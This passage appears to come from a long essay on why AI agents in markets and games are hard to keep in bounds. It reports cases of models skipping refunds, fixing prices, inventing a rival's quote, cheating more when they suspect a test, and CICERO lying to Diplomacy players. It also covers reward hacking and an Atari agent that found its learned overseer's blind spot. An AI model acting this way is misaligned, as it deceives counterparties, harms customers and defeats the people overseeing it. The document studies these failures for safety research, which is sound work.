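There is less evidence from jobs closer to management. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. Garra's warning to pricing agents also only partly helped. A stated rule will probably help in most cases, and training on the rule will probably help more. A firm that relies on either one alone should expect some breaches.

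### Are the models only playing a game?

The main objection to Vending-Bench is that the models may recognize it as a simulation. Bluffing in poker doesn't make a player a liar, and a model harms nobody by keeping the money of customers it recognizes as simulated. The models' notes give this objection some support. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 argued that the simulation allowed price coordination. The instruction to do whatever it takes also makes it more natural to treat the task as a game.

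The comparison with poker is weaker than it looks, though, because poker players have all agreed to a game that allows bluffing. The rival machines in the Arena might count as fellow players, but a customer asking for a refund has not agreed to such a game. A person who ran the same simulation and knew it was fake might still pay the refunds, out of habit or because that is how they think a shop should be run.

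Fable 5 seems to have excused some acts, but not others, on the grounds that the simulation wasn't real. It said that price-fixing was wrong "even in a simulation", and it refused to commit insurance fraud that would have hurt no real insurer. If it had treated the whole simulation as make-believe, it would have had no reason to refuse.

CheatBench is less open to the objection because most of its tasks look like office work or a job interview. Agents can still suspect a trap, however. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the runs where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested, and in 62.3 percent of the others. Suspicion may not be the cause, since an agent that has found the bait has more reason to be suspicious. But the result doesn't support the hope that agents cheat only when they fail to notice the test.

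By contrast, Schoen and colleagues found that their models behaved better when they were more aware of being tested. A model can therefore behave worse in a simulation than in real work if it thinks nobody will get hurt, or better if it thinks somebody is watching. The Arena's figures are good evidence that these models can form cartels and will do so under some beliefs about their situation, but they are not forecasts of how often deployed agents would.

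Those beliefs can be wrong. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. A language-model agent running a real shop sees emails, balances and replies from its tools, which are the same things it sees in Vending-Bench. If it wrongly decides that the shop is simulated, it may deny refunds to real customers.

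## Why are the bounds hard to write down?

The reminder "Don't cheat!" left each agent to decide what counted as cheating. A more exact rule would leave less to their judgment, but for many of the bounds that matter in a contest, nobody has found exact wording that works.

### Patterns made of permitted acts

A rule about single orders can't forbid spoofing, because honest traders also place every kind of order that a spoofer uses. The eight actions in Byrd's example are a purchase, three low bids, a sale and three cancellations. Even if each cancellation has to follow a bid, these actions can come in 280 sequences, and only some of those look like spoofing.

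A rule that describes the suspicious sequences instead of listing them can miss spoofing and catch legitimate trading. If the rule forbids a trader to cancel bids within a second of selling, for example, an agent could wait two seconds. The rule would also catch a trader who buys some shares, bids for more, hears that the company has lost its biggest customer, and at once sells everything and cancels the bids. That trader has done the same eight things in the same order as the spoofer, and differs only in why they placed the bids.

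### A law that turns on intent

American law builds this difference into its definition of spoofing. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has banned the practice, which means placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), said that recklessness is not enough and that a trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade has not spoofed. It also said that a single order can break the law if the trader had the forbidden intent, even if somebody accepts part of the order before the trader cancels the rest. The regulator set no numerical threshold and said it would look at all the facts of each case.

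Two neighbouring bans in the same section require less proof about the trader's state of mind. The first applies on venues that do not match orders automatically, where a trader may not buy at more than the lowest price on offer, whatever the reason. A program could check this. The second forbids disrupting the close of trading deliberately or recklessly. The first ban shows that legislators can write a bound without mentioning intent, but they could hardly do so for spoofing, because a ban on cancelling orders would also stop much honest trading.

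Courts usually have to infer intent from circumstances. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a trader whose software had earned $1.4 million in about ten weeks. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled its large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as anyone accepted part of one. On one exchange, 36 percent of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. His lawyers argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished him from other traders. The court answered that legitimate traders cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia never meant to trade on the large orders.

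A learned policy offers much less evidence of this kind. Nobody asked Byrd's agent for a decoy, and it contains only estimates of each action's value, with no cancellation rule that a court could read. Nothing in the agent clearly amounts to a plan to cancel when it places a low bid, and its designer may have wanted only profit. Other traders would lose just as much money as they would to deliberate spoofing, but Byrd notes that such inadvertent spoofing may not be a violation under the regulator's reading.

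Instead of judging intent, a developer could test why the agent's bids are profitable by running it in a simulator twice, once with its bids visible to other traders and once with them hidden. If the bids are profitable only when visible, the profit comes from other traders' reactions and not from the chance to buy. This test needs simulated traders who react as real ones do. It would also flag some honest traders, since a large sincere bid can move prices too.

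### Deception that the contest allows

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of intent by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or desires, so it covers Byrd's agent. It also covers Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding, even though a poker program has to bluff to play well.

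Whether deception is out of bounds depends largely on what the deceived person has agreed to. Poker players all know that a large bet may hide a weak hand. In the board game Diplomacy, players can break the promises they make while negotiating, and experienced players expect some betrayal. A supplier has not agreed to play such a game, so when Claude Fable 5 invented a competitor's lower quote, it exploited the supplier's trust. The same message would be harmless in a bargaining game whose players all knew that quotes might be fictional, so a filter that reads only the agent's messages could not tell the two cases apart.

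### Was CICERO honest?

Meta held its Diplomacy agent, CICERO, to a stricter bound than the game's rules do. When Meta released CICERO in 2022, its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. The written bound was narrower than these descriptions suggest. As the essay *we need to talk about cicero* explains, each message was supposed to match the moves CICERO planned when it sent the message, but CICERO could change its plan afterward.

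Park and colleagues found what they call premeditated deception in the game transcripts. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes and later told a human player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A rule about planned moves could not have prevented this lie, which wasn't about a move.

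CICERO could technically have kept to its rule even in the North Sea, by changing its plan between one message and the next. *we need to talk about cicero* raises this possibility and calls it an absurd way to think about deception. People assume that an intention lasts longer than a few seconds, and that someone who drops a promised plan should warn whoever is relying on it. The rule included neither assumption, and it had to compete with the much more precise goal of winning.

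Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) give a more favourable picture in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games between people and CICERO and used a program to compare players' messages with their later moves. CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 percent of their messages to one another. But because CICERO wrote far more messages, the number of broken commitments per player was nearly equal, at about 1.3 per game for CICERO and 1.4 for a human. The counts are also rough, because only about half of the program's detections were correct and it could not recognise a broken alliance.

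The players themselves thought CICERO less honest than people, marking 14.4 percent of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other humans. They knew that a computer was playing, which may have made them suspicious. They were also bad at spotting lies, catching only five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other.

The two sides disagree about what honesty requires, so more data would not settle this dispute. An agent can mean every message when it sends it and still betray its allies later. A developer who wants an honest negotiator has to decide how long a promise lasts, what may excuse breaking it, and whom the agent must tell about breaking it.

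### Why nobody can list everything

Even when people agree about how an agent should behave, they can't foresee every situation it will meet. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to writing a contract, which economists and lawyers have long studied. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that both parties take for granted, such as that the seller needn't deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas.

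Contracts have such gaps because people can't imagine every circumstance, because covering the unlikely ones costs more than it is worth, and because some terms depend on facts that no court could verify. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook cases, engineering takes time, and no known method can teach an agent some of what they want. People sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

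Human contracts work because other institutions and customs fill their gaps. A person whose contract pays for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase, though the contract never mentions vases. Courts read *implied terms* into agreements, and the worker could also lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. None of this restrains a robot rewarded for each box. Adding a clause against breaking vases would not be enough, because most people would accept a broken vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, unless perhaps the patients held the vase sacred.

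One remedy from economics is to give the agent a stake in the wider results, as if it owned the firm. A trading agent's reward could depend on fines, lost clients and bad publicity as well as profit. This would discourage many acts that nobody had thought to list, but it would do little to prevent undetected misconduct or harm that doesn't affect the firm.

### Harm that no single agent causes

Forty funds might each limit their trading agent to selling 2 percent of a share's usual daily volume, because a sale of that size hardly moves the price. But if the agents have learned from similar data and all respond to the same signal, they may together try to sell 80 percent of that volume. The price could collapse even though every agent kept to its limit, and no fund could see the danger in its own records.

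A limit of 0.25 percent would hold the total to 10 percent, but it would also hamper each fund on the many days when the others aren't selling. The right limit for one agent depends on what the others are about to do, which it can't observe. The trend-followers in Aldridge's model are also hard to bound. They can prolong a fall in prices without misleading anyone, so a rule against false orders would not affect them.

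### When can a proxy not be gamed?

A designer might accept that a reward will leave things out and look for one whose omissions do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy can exist. They call a proxy and the true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

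where J is the total reward a policy can expect. In other words, a change that looks like an improvement by the proxy makes things worse in truth. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a higher proxy score can never mean a lower true one.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on what happens at each step. Suppose the set of available policies contains an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. Then a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that do nearly as well as the best one, or to policies with almost no randomness, doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

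A small example shows how demanding this is. Each day an agent trades honestly, does nothing or spoofs.

| | Honest trade | Nothing | Spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Proxy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy can rank an agent that spoofs above one that does nothing, although it looks safe because spoofing earns no credit. An agent that always does nothing has a proxy score and a true score of 0. One that trades honestly half the time and spoofs the other half has an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true score of −4.5.

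The same thing happens in general because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum: how often the agent takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for doing so, added up over all states and actions. Unless the two rewards weight these frequencies in the same way, some small shift in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities in every direction can make that shift.

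The result changes if the agent has a finite number of policies. An agent that has to choose one of the three actions and stick to it has three policies, and the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

Finding a safe reward still takes care. In their example, a robot decides which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though this leaves out the kitchen. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

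The theorem does not imply that optimising a hackable proxy will lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". In the trading example, an agent that fully optimised the proxy would trade honestly every day, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts as hacking only cases where optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that rewards corrected by its method are not hackable. This guarantee is weak if the base policy itself earns little true reward.

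The three-action proxy is acceptable under the looser definition, but profit in Byrd's market probably isn't. Profit may be a fair guide to useful trading among ordinary traders, but the agent that maximised it did far more damage than an ordinary trader would. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if designers let an agent optimise a reward at all, they should restrict the policies it can choose or limit how hard it optimises.

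### Language models that already know the norm

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected that any robust solution would let an AI system consult the norms around it, as the person carrying boxes does. Today's language models can already do much of this. Nobody needs to tell them to avoid vases, for example, and CheatBench relies on their common sense about what honest work involves.

This largely removes the need to list every prohibited act. It also helps with patterns and deception, since a language model can consider a whole sequence of orders in context, or recognise that deceiving a supplier is different from bluffing in poker. Its written reasoning may also provide some evidence of intent, which Byrd's agent could not. That evidence is unreliable, though. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that it should not open a colleague's file and then opened it.

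Knowing the norm helps less where people disagree about it, as they do about CICERO's promises. One fund's agent could also know the norm and still not know what the other thirty-nine are about to sell. And if developers use a language model's judgments as a training reward, they are training on a proxy. A grader that is right about almost every case may still rank some bad policies above better ones, and training can select those bad policies.

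The larger problem is that an agent can know a norm without having a reason to follow it. The worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example knows that breaking the vase would be wrong and expects to suffer for it. Fable 5 also knew that price-fixing was wrong, but its score counted only money.

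## Can constraints and action filters keep an agent in bounds?

Constraints and action filters can hold an agent to a limit that a program can check exactly, such as the largest order it may place. They work much less well for a bound like "do not mislead other traders", because the program enforces a proxy for the bound and the agent can profit wherever the two differ. A constraint works during training by changing which policy scores best, while an action filter blocks a forbidden action when the agent chooses it. The usual kind of constraint limits only average harm, so it can still allow rare disasters.

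### A penalty or a separate limit

The simplest way to discourage an action is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a trading agent's owner wants at most 50 cancelled orders a day, and each cancellation, up to 200, brings the agent an extra $1.20 of profit. If the penalty is $1 per cancellation, the agent still gains 20 cents from each one and cancels 200 orders. If the penalty is $1.50, it cancels none. At $1.20, it does equally well with any number of cancellations up to 200, so no fixed penalty per cancellation makes it stop at 50.

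Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They prove that the jump from one extreme to the other can also occur in a simple problem with a curved trade-off. Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of the 20 penalties they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, landed on 70 percent, though a finer search might have found one that did. They also argue that penalties make accountability harder, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 50 to 80 visibly changes the rule.

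A constrained decision problem states the limit separately from the reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. The cost can be any harm the designer is able to count. The usual way to solve the problem is to train the agent on

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round of training it changes to

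max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty therefore grows while the agent is over budget and shrinks while it is under. In Ramirez and colleagues' classifier test, this method landed on the target with 15 of the 20 values they tried for η.

In the cancellation example, let η be one cent and let the penalty start at zero. The agent cancels 200 orders, which is 150 too many, so the penalty rises to $1.50. The next day it cancels none, and the penalty falls by 50 cents to $1.00. It then cancels 200 again, which raises the penalty to $2.50, and the penalty takes three days without cancellations to return to $1.00. From then on the agent cancels 200 orders one day in four, an average of exactly 50 a day.

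Smoother adjustments can stop such swings during training, but the constraint still allows them. For example, a finished policy that cancels 200 orders on a random quarter of days satisfies the constraint.

### Harm that fits inside an average

The same arithmetic can allow a disaster. Call one complete run of a task, such as a day's trading, an *episode*, and suppose that an agent causes a harm of 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000 and none in the others. Its average harm per episode is 0.1, well within a limit of 0.5. The agent could make the disaster five times as likely and still comply, and it would have a reason to do so if the risk were profitable. *SteinGate* (2026) describes this as balancing rare catastrophes against many safe episodes.

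A designer can limit the probability of harm instead, by requiring that

P(C > c) ≤ p,

where C is the cost of an episode. With c = 100 and p at one in 100,000, the agent fails. This kind of limit ignores how bad a disaster is once it passes the threshold, so a harm of 1,000 counts the same as a harm of a million.

Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If α is 10 percent, one in every 1,000 of these episodes is the disaster, so their average cost is 1,000/1,000 = 1, which breaks the limit of 0.5. If α is 1 percent, the average is 10. If α is 20 percent, the average is only 0.5 and the agent passes, so too large a fraction gives little protection.

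Both limits need examples of the bad cases. In 100 test episodes, the worst tenth is ten episodes and the worst hundredth is one. Estimating the worst one in 10,000 from ten episodes would require 100,000 test episodes. If the disaster never occurs in the sample, neither limit will detect it. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam, 2025) proves that a training method for limits of this general type converges under common assumptions, but a convergence proof can't make up for missing examples. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost predictors and adds a penalty where they disagree, without treating the disagreement as a probability of disaster.

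### Can training control the worst cases?

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five common algorithms on tasks in which a simulated robot moves among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. After training, the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, which the training was meant to prevent. A clearer case of an average hiding bad episodes came from a task in which the robot pushes a box. One method's average cost there was 8, well within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76.

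Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter families of methods in the hazard tasks, including some that target the worst cases directly. As they tightened the limits, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth still exceeded five times the budget. The results were much better in tasks where a simulated body has to run without breaking a speed limit. Several methods there kept even the worst tenth within budget and still earned a high reward.

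The researchers' explanation is that safe and rewarding episodes were common in the running tasks and rare in the tasks with hazards. They present this as an association, since every success came from one type of task. If the pattern holds more widely, worst-case limits should be easiest to meet in contests that an agent can often win honestly. Byrd's market may be such a contest, because the trading agent that could not spoof still made money on most days, though its owner would have to accept a much lower profit.

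### How a shield works

A constraint in training lets the agent try the forbidden action and learn from the result. A *shield* checks each proposed action and blocks those that could lead to a violation, so the agent need not make the mistake even once. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how engineers build one. Suppose an agent must never hold more than 1,000 shares:

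1. Engineers write a model of the possible situations, the agent's actions and everything the market might do in response.
2. They mark the unsafe states, which here are those with more than 1,000 shares.
3. A program works backwards and marks as dangerous every state from which the market could force a violation whatever the agent did. Holding 800 shares with open bids for 250 is dangerous, because other traders might accept all the bids before the agent can cancel them.
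4. The program repeats this for states from which the market could force the agent into a dangerous one, until it finds no more.
5. When the agent is running, the shield allows only actions that avoid the dangerous states. An agent with 800 shares and open bids for 150 may bid for 50 more but not for 100.

The shield can either show the agent only the permitted actions or replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one. To do this, it needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) accepts that some approximate model of this kind is unavoidable. If the model is right, the agent never breaks the rule, whatever it has learned, but the shield gives no protection in states that the model wrongly classifies as harmless. Such a model is easy to write for a rule about share counts, but a shield against spoofing would need a model of what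 other traders conclude from the agent's orders.

Sometimes every action carries some risk, as when a drone flies between buildings in gusty wind. A probabilistic shield then allows any action after which the agent can still keep the chance of harm below a threshold. The threshold applies only to future risk, so risks already taken don't count toward it. An agent that takes a 0.1 percent risk 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one accident, even if each step passed the check.

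Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the chance of harm and avoid interfering with agents that already keep to it. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a button that causes harm, and the limit is 50 percent. An agent that would press the button only in the first room is within the limit, while one that would press it in either room is not. The shield sees only the room that the coin picked. If it allows the button in both rooms, it lets the unsafe agent through, and if it blocks the button in the first room, it interferes with the safe one. Their shields therefore guarantee the limit but sometimes block actions needlessly.

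Even an imperfect shield can help a lot. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Agents shielded with risk thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent had only a few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but never stopped having accidents, so nobody could have judged its safety from its reward.

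### Forty-three rules for Atari games

Most Atari games have no complete written model, but a program can save the emulator's state, try some moves and then restore it. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) uses this method to test and shield agents on 43 safety rules across about 30 games. Some rules are easy to follow, such as not letting a gun overheat. Others require nearly perfect play, such as bowling a strike every time, so most people would not call every violation unsafe.

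The researchers ran seven trained agents from 30 starting points per game and counted a rule as kept only if the agent never broke it. Agents kept the rule in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule. All seven agents broke 24 of the rules, and all seven kept only four. The paper's conclusion calls the remaining violations "(relatively) rare", but its results don't support that. In most cases an agent either kept a rule from all 30 starting points or broke it from all 30. The violations were mostly habits that a short test would reveal, unlike the rare falls of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid.

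The shield checks five steps ahead and picks the agent's highest-ranked action among those that can still lead to five safe steps. If there are none, it leaves the agent's choice unchanged. Giacobbe and Kroening added it to two of the agents without retraining them. Both agents then followed every rule in the group that needs only short foresight, including the one about the gun. But with or without the shield, one agent had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 rules, and the other had none on 21. In bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss, so a shield that checks only five steps ahead detects the miss far too late to prevent it.

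The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. A game with 18 possible actions has about 1.9 million sequences of five moves and 34 million of six. The shield avoids most of this computation by following the agent's own plan until it meets a violation. It did not lower the agents' scores, which rose slightly on average. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest that this small gain explains the original problem, since agents received little reward in training for following rules that hardly affect the score.

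A trading firm would have a harder time because it cannot save the state of a live market, test an order, and then restore that state. Its shield would have to look ahead in a simulator, so it would be only as reliable as the simulator's model of how other traders react.

### When the overseer is itself a learner

If engineers can't write down what is unsafe, they can ask a person to point it out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every forbidden action. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the rules for what to block were simple, the Blocker prevented every violation.

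Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by breaking the rule, which was not to lose a life on the first level. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of that level, where it earned more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and at first deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer.

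The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. Deaths fell twentyfold but still occurred in one of every 10,000 frames.

The agent tried actions at random, and reward reinforced whatever got past the Blocker, so training became a search for the Blocker's mistakes. The agent needed no notion of deception for this to happen. If a developer used a recogniser like Byrd's as a constraint, training would search for its mistakes in the same way.

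Even a correctly specified limit can leave an agent at its edge. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the standard result that if a limit on expected cost holds the reward down, the best policy lies exactly on the limit. An agent that profits from cancelling orders and is allowed to cancel 50 will cancel 50. A small error in measuring the cost can then put it over the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) write in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that training is also often unstable near the limit, and they use a penalty that starts to rise before the agent reaches it. A designer can get a similar margin by training to a limit of 40 when the real one is 50. This margin helps with small errors but would not have helped in Road Runner, where the Blocker did not flag the corner as dangerous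 at all.

Removing the overseer after training would be a mistake, though. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were heavily penalized for forbidden actions but not blocked from taking them, and these agents never stopped taking them. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalties that reminded it to stay away, and the probability it gave to the forbidden move drifted between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

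Rare violations also make training data for a learned overseer slow to collect. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of forbidden actions, which took about four hours to collect because the untrained agent attempted one in every 166 observations. If the agent had attempted one in every 100,000, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching.

### Exact checks, and what they leave out

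A filter that applies an exact rule does not have the Blocker's weakness. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, let language models plan how to charge and discharge a battery. A checker simulates each plan and carries out only the opening steps that respect every physical limit and do not cost too much. If it rejects the first step, a conventional solver takes over for that step. One 12-billion-parameter model broke the limits in 98 percent of runs on its own and in none with the checker. An attacking program with exact knowledge of the checker got nothing past it and only slowed the system down. The guarantee requires limits that a program can check exactly and a solver that always has a safe action available. Many limits on a trading account meet the first condition.

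*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that research and trade shares. The agent can only propose an order. A separate gate checks the order against the user's mandate, which covers the permitted instruments, order size, exposure, leverage, daily activity and an expiry date, and it rejects every order if the user has halted trading. The agent cannot extend the mandate, however convincing its research is. If the broker's reply is lost, the software checks what happened to the order before resending it, so the agent doesn't buy twice. The system passed all 250 of the researchers' boundary tests, 74 of them on the order gate, in simulation with the network switched off. Wu and colleagues warn that the gate checks only orders sent through it, so an agent with unrestricted command-line access needs further isolation.

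These controls limit what the agent may do with the account, but an agent can spoof within those limits. Suppose the mandate permits trading in one stock, with orders of up to 1,500 shares, $100,000 of exposure and 50 messages a day. The agent buys 500 shares at $10.02, places three bids for 1,500 each at $9.99, sells its shares after the price rises and cancels the bids. It has sent eight messages, and even if every bid had been filled, it would have held about $50,000 of stock. Every order passes the gate because the mandate limits individual orders and running totals but has no rule about what the sequence of orders leads other traders to believe.

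A tighter limit on order size would reduce the damage but would not change this, because Byrd's agent earned far more with bids half that size than when it could not place such bids.

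## Does it help to limit how hard an agent optimises?

Limiting how hard an agent optimises can help if it keeps the agent close to behaviour that people have good reason to trust. Otherwise, it does not reliably make the agent safer. The approach is attractive because, unlike a shield or a recogniser, it does not require designers to describe the forbidden behaviour. Instead, they assume that the harms they forgot to list come mostly from extreme or unusual strategies, and steer the agent away from those.

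### Why "good enough" is not safe enough

A *satisficing* agent accepts any result above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Suppose a trading agent's owner asks for at least $400 a day. An honest strategy earns $450 on average but misses the target on two days in five, while spoofing earns $20,000 and almost never misses. If the agent maximises its chance of reaching $400, it spoofs. If it accepts any strategy that averages at least $400, both strategies qualify and it has no reason to prefer the honest one.

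A satisficer could also reach its target by building a second agent that maximises profit, because a modest target doesn't limit how the agent meets it. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes this as an obvious objection to satisficing.

### Quantilizers

Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted set of actions. The trusted set might be the actions human traders take, weighted by how often they take them. For example, an agent with 10,000 recorded days of human trading and a q of 1 percent would rank the days by expected profit and copy one of the best 100 at random.

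The random choice gives a guarantee about harms that nobody has listed. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted traders take action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. If an action is below the cut-off, Q(a) is zero. If it is above, the quantilizer takes it 1/q times as often as the traders do, because it rescales the top fraction to add up to 1. An action exactly at the cut-off falls somewhere between, so for every action

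Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted traders.

Suppose the human traders break a rule on 1 day in 10,000. With a q of 1 percent, the agent breaks it on at most 1 day in 100. It reaches that limit if the rule-breaking day is among the 100 most profitable of the 10,000, which is likely if breaking the rule is profitable. A maximiser would copy that day every time if it was the most profitable. One day in 100 is still two or three breaches in a trading year, so a firm might prefer a q of 10 percent, which allows at most 1 in 1,000 but earns less.

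The guarantee depends on how the traders behave. If they spoof on 1 day in 100 and those are their most profitable days, the top 1 percent consists entirely of spoofing and the agent spoofs every day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of past winners would be a poor source if some of them cheated.

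A quantilizer's safety also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a scheme has three steps, each of which honest traders take one time in 100 for unrelated reasons. They would complete it by accident once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with a q of 1 percent that chose each step separately could complete it every time, because the factor of 100 applies three times. Spoofing is a sequence of ordinary orders, so a quantilizer that chose one order at a time could learn to spoof from traders who never had. To keep the factor from compounding across orders, it would have to choose a whole day's strategy at once, and a firm has far fewer recorded days than orders.

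Unlisted benefits can weaken the guarantee too. Suppose each of the traders' honest days does the market 1 unit of good, but 1 day in 100 does 99 units of harm. Their average effect is zero, yet a quantilizer that copied only the harmful days would do 99 units of harm every day. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a weaker guarantee still holds if the unlisted benefits have a known upper limit. If they could be arbitrarily large, the only method with a guarantee is to copy the trusted source without any ranking.

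Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with faulty rewards. The agents trained to maximise these rewards exploited them. One that played video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximisers did. But only one, a 1 percent quantilizer controlling a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation of the human players. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation. A shortage of examples may partly explain this, since the best 1 percent of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

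### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit. They train the model on a reward learned from human judgments and subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

maximise E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀).

Here U is the proxy reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's actions, where π/π₀ is how many times more likely an action is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Because it is an average, a policy can make a few rare actions enormously more likely and incur only a small penalty.

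Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can defeat the penalty when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the reward has glitches that earn a high proxy score but have no real value. In the example below, a glitch 1,000 times as large is a million times as rare.

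| Glitch's proxy reward | Old probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 |

The larger glitch brings the same gain with almost no penalty, and the penalty is even smaller for still larger glitches. An agent can therefore get any amount of proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the reference policy and no more useful. If the probability fell exponentially with size, making a large glitch likely enough to gain 10 would always incur a penalty of about 10. A 1 percent quantilizer avoids this weakness because it can make an action at most 100 times as likely as the reference policy does, so it could gain no more than 0.1 from the first glitch and 0.0001 from the second.

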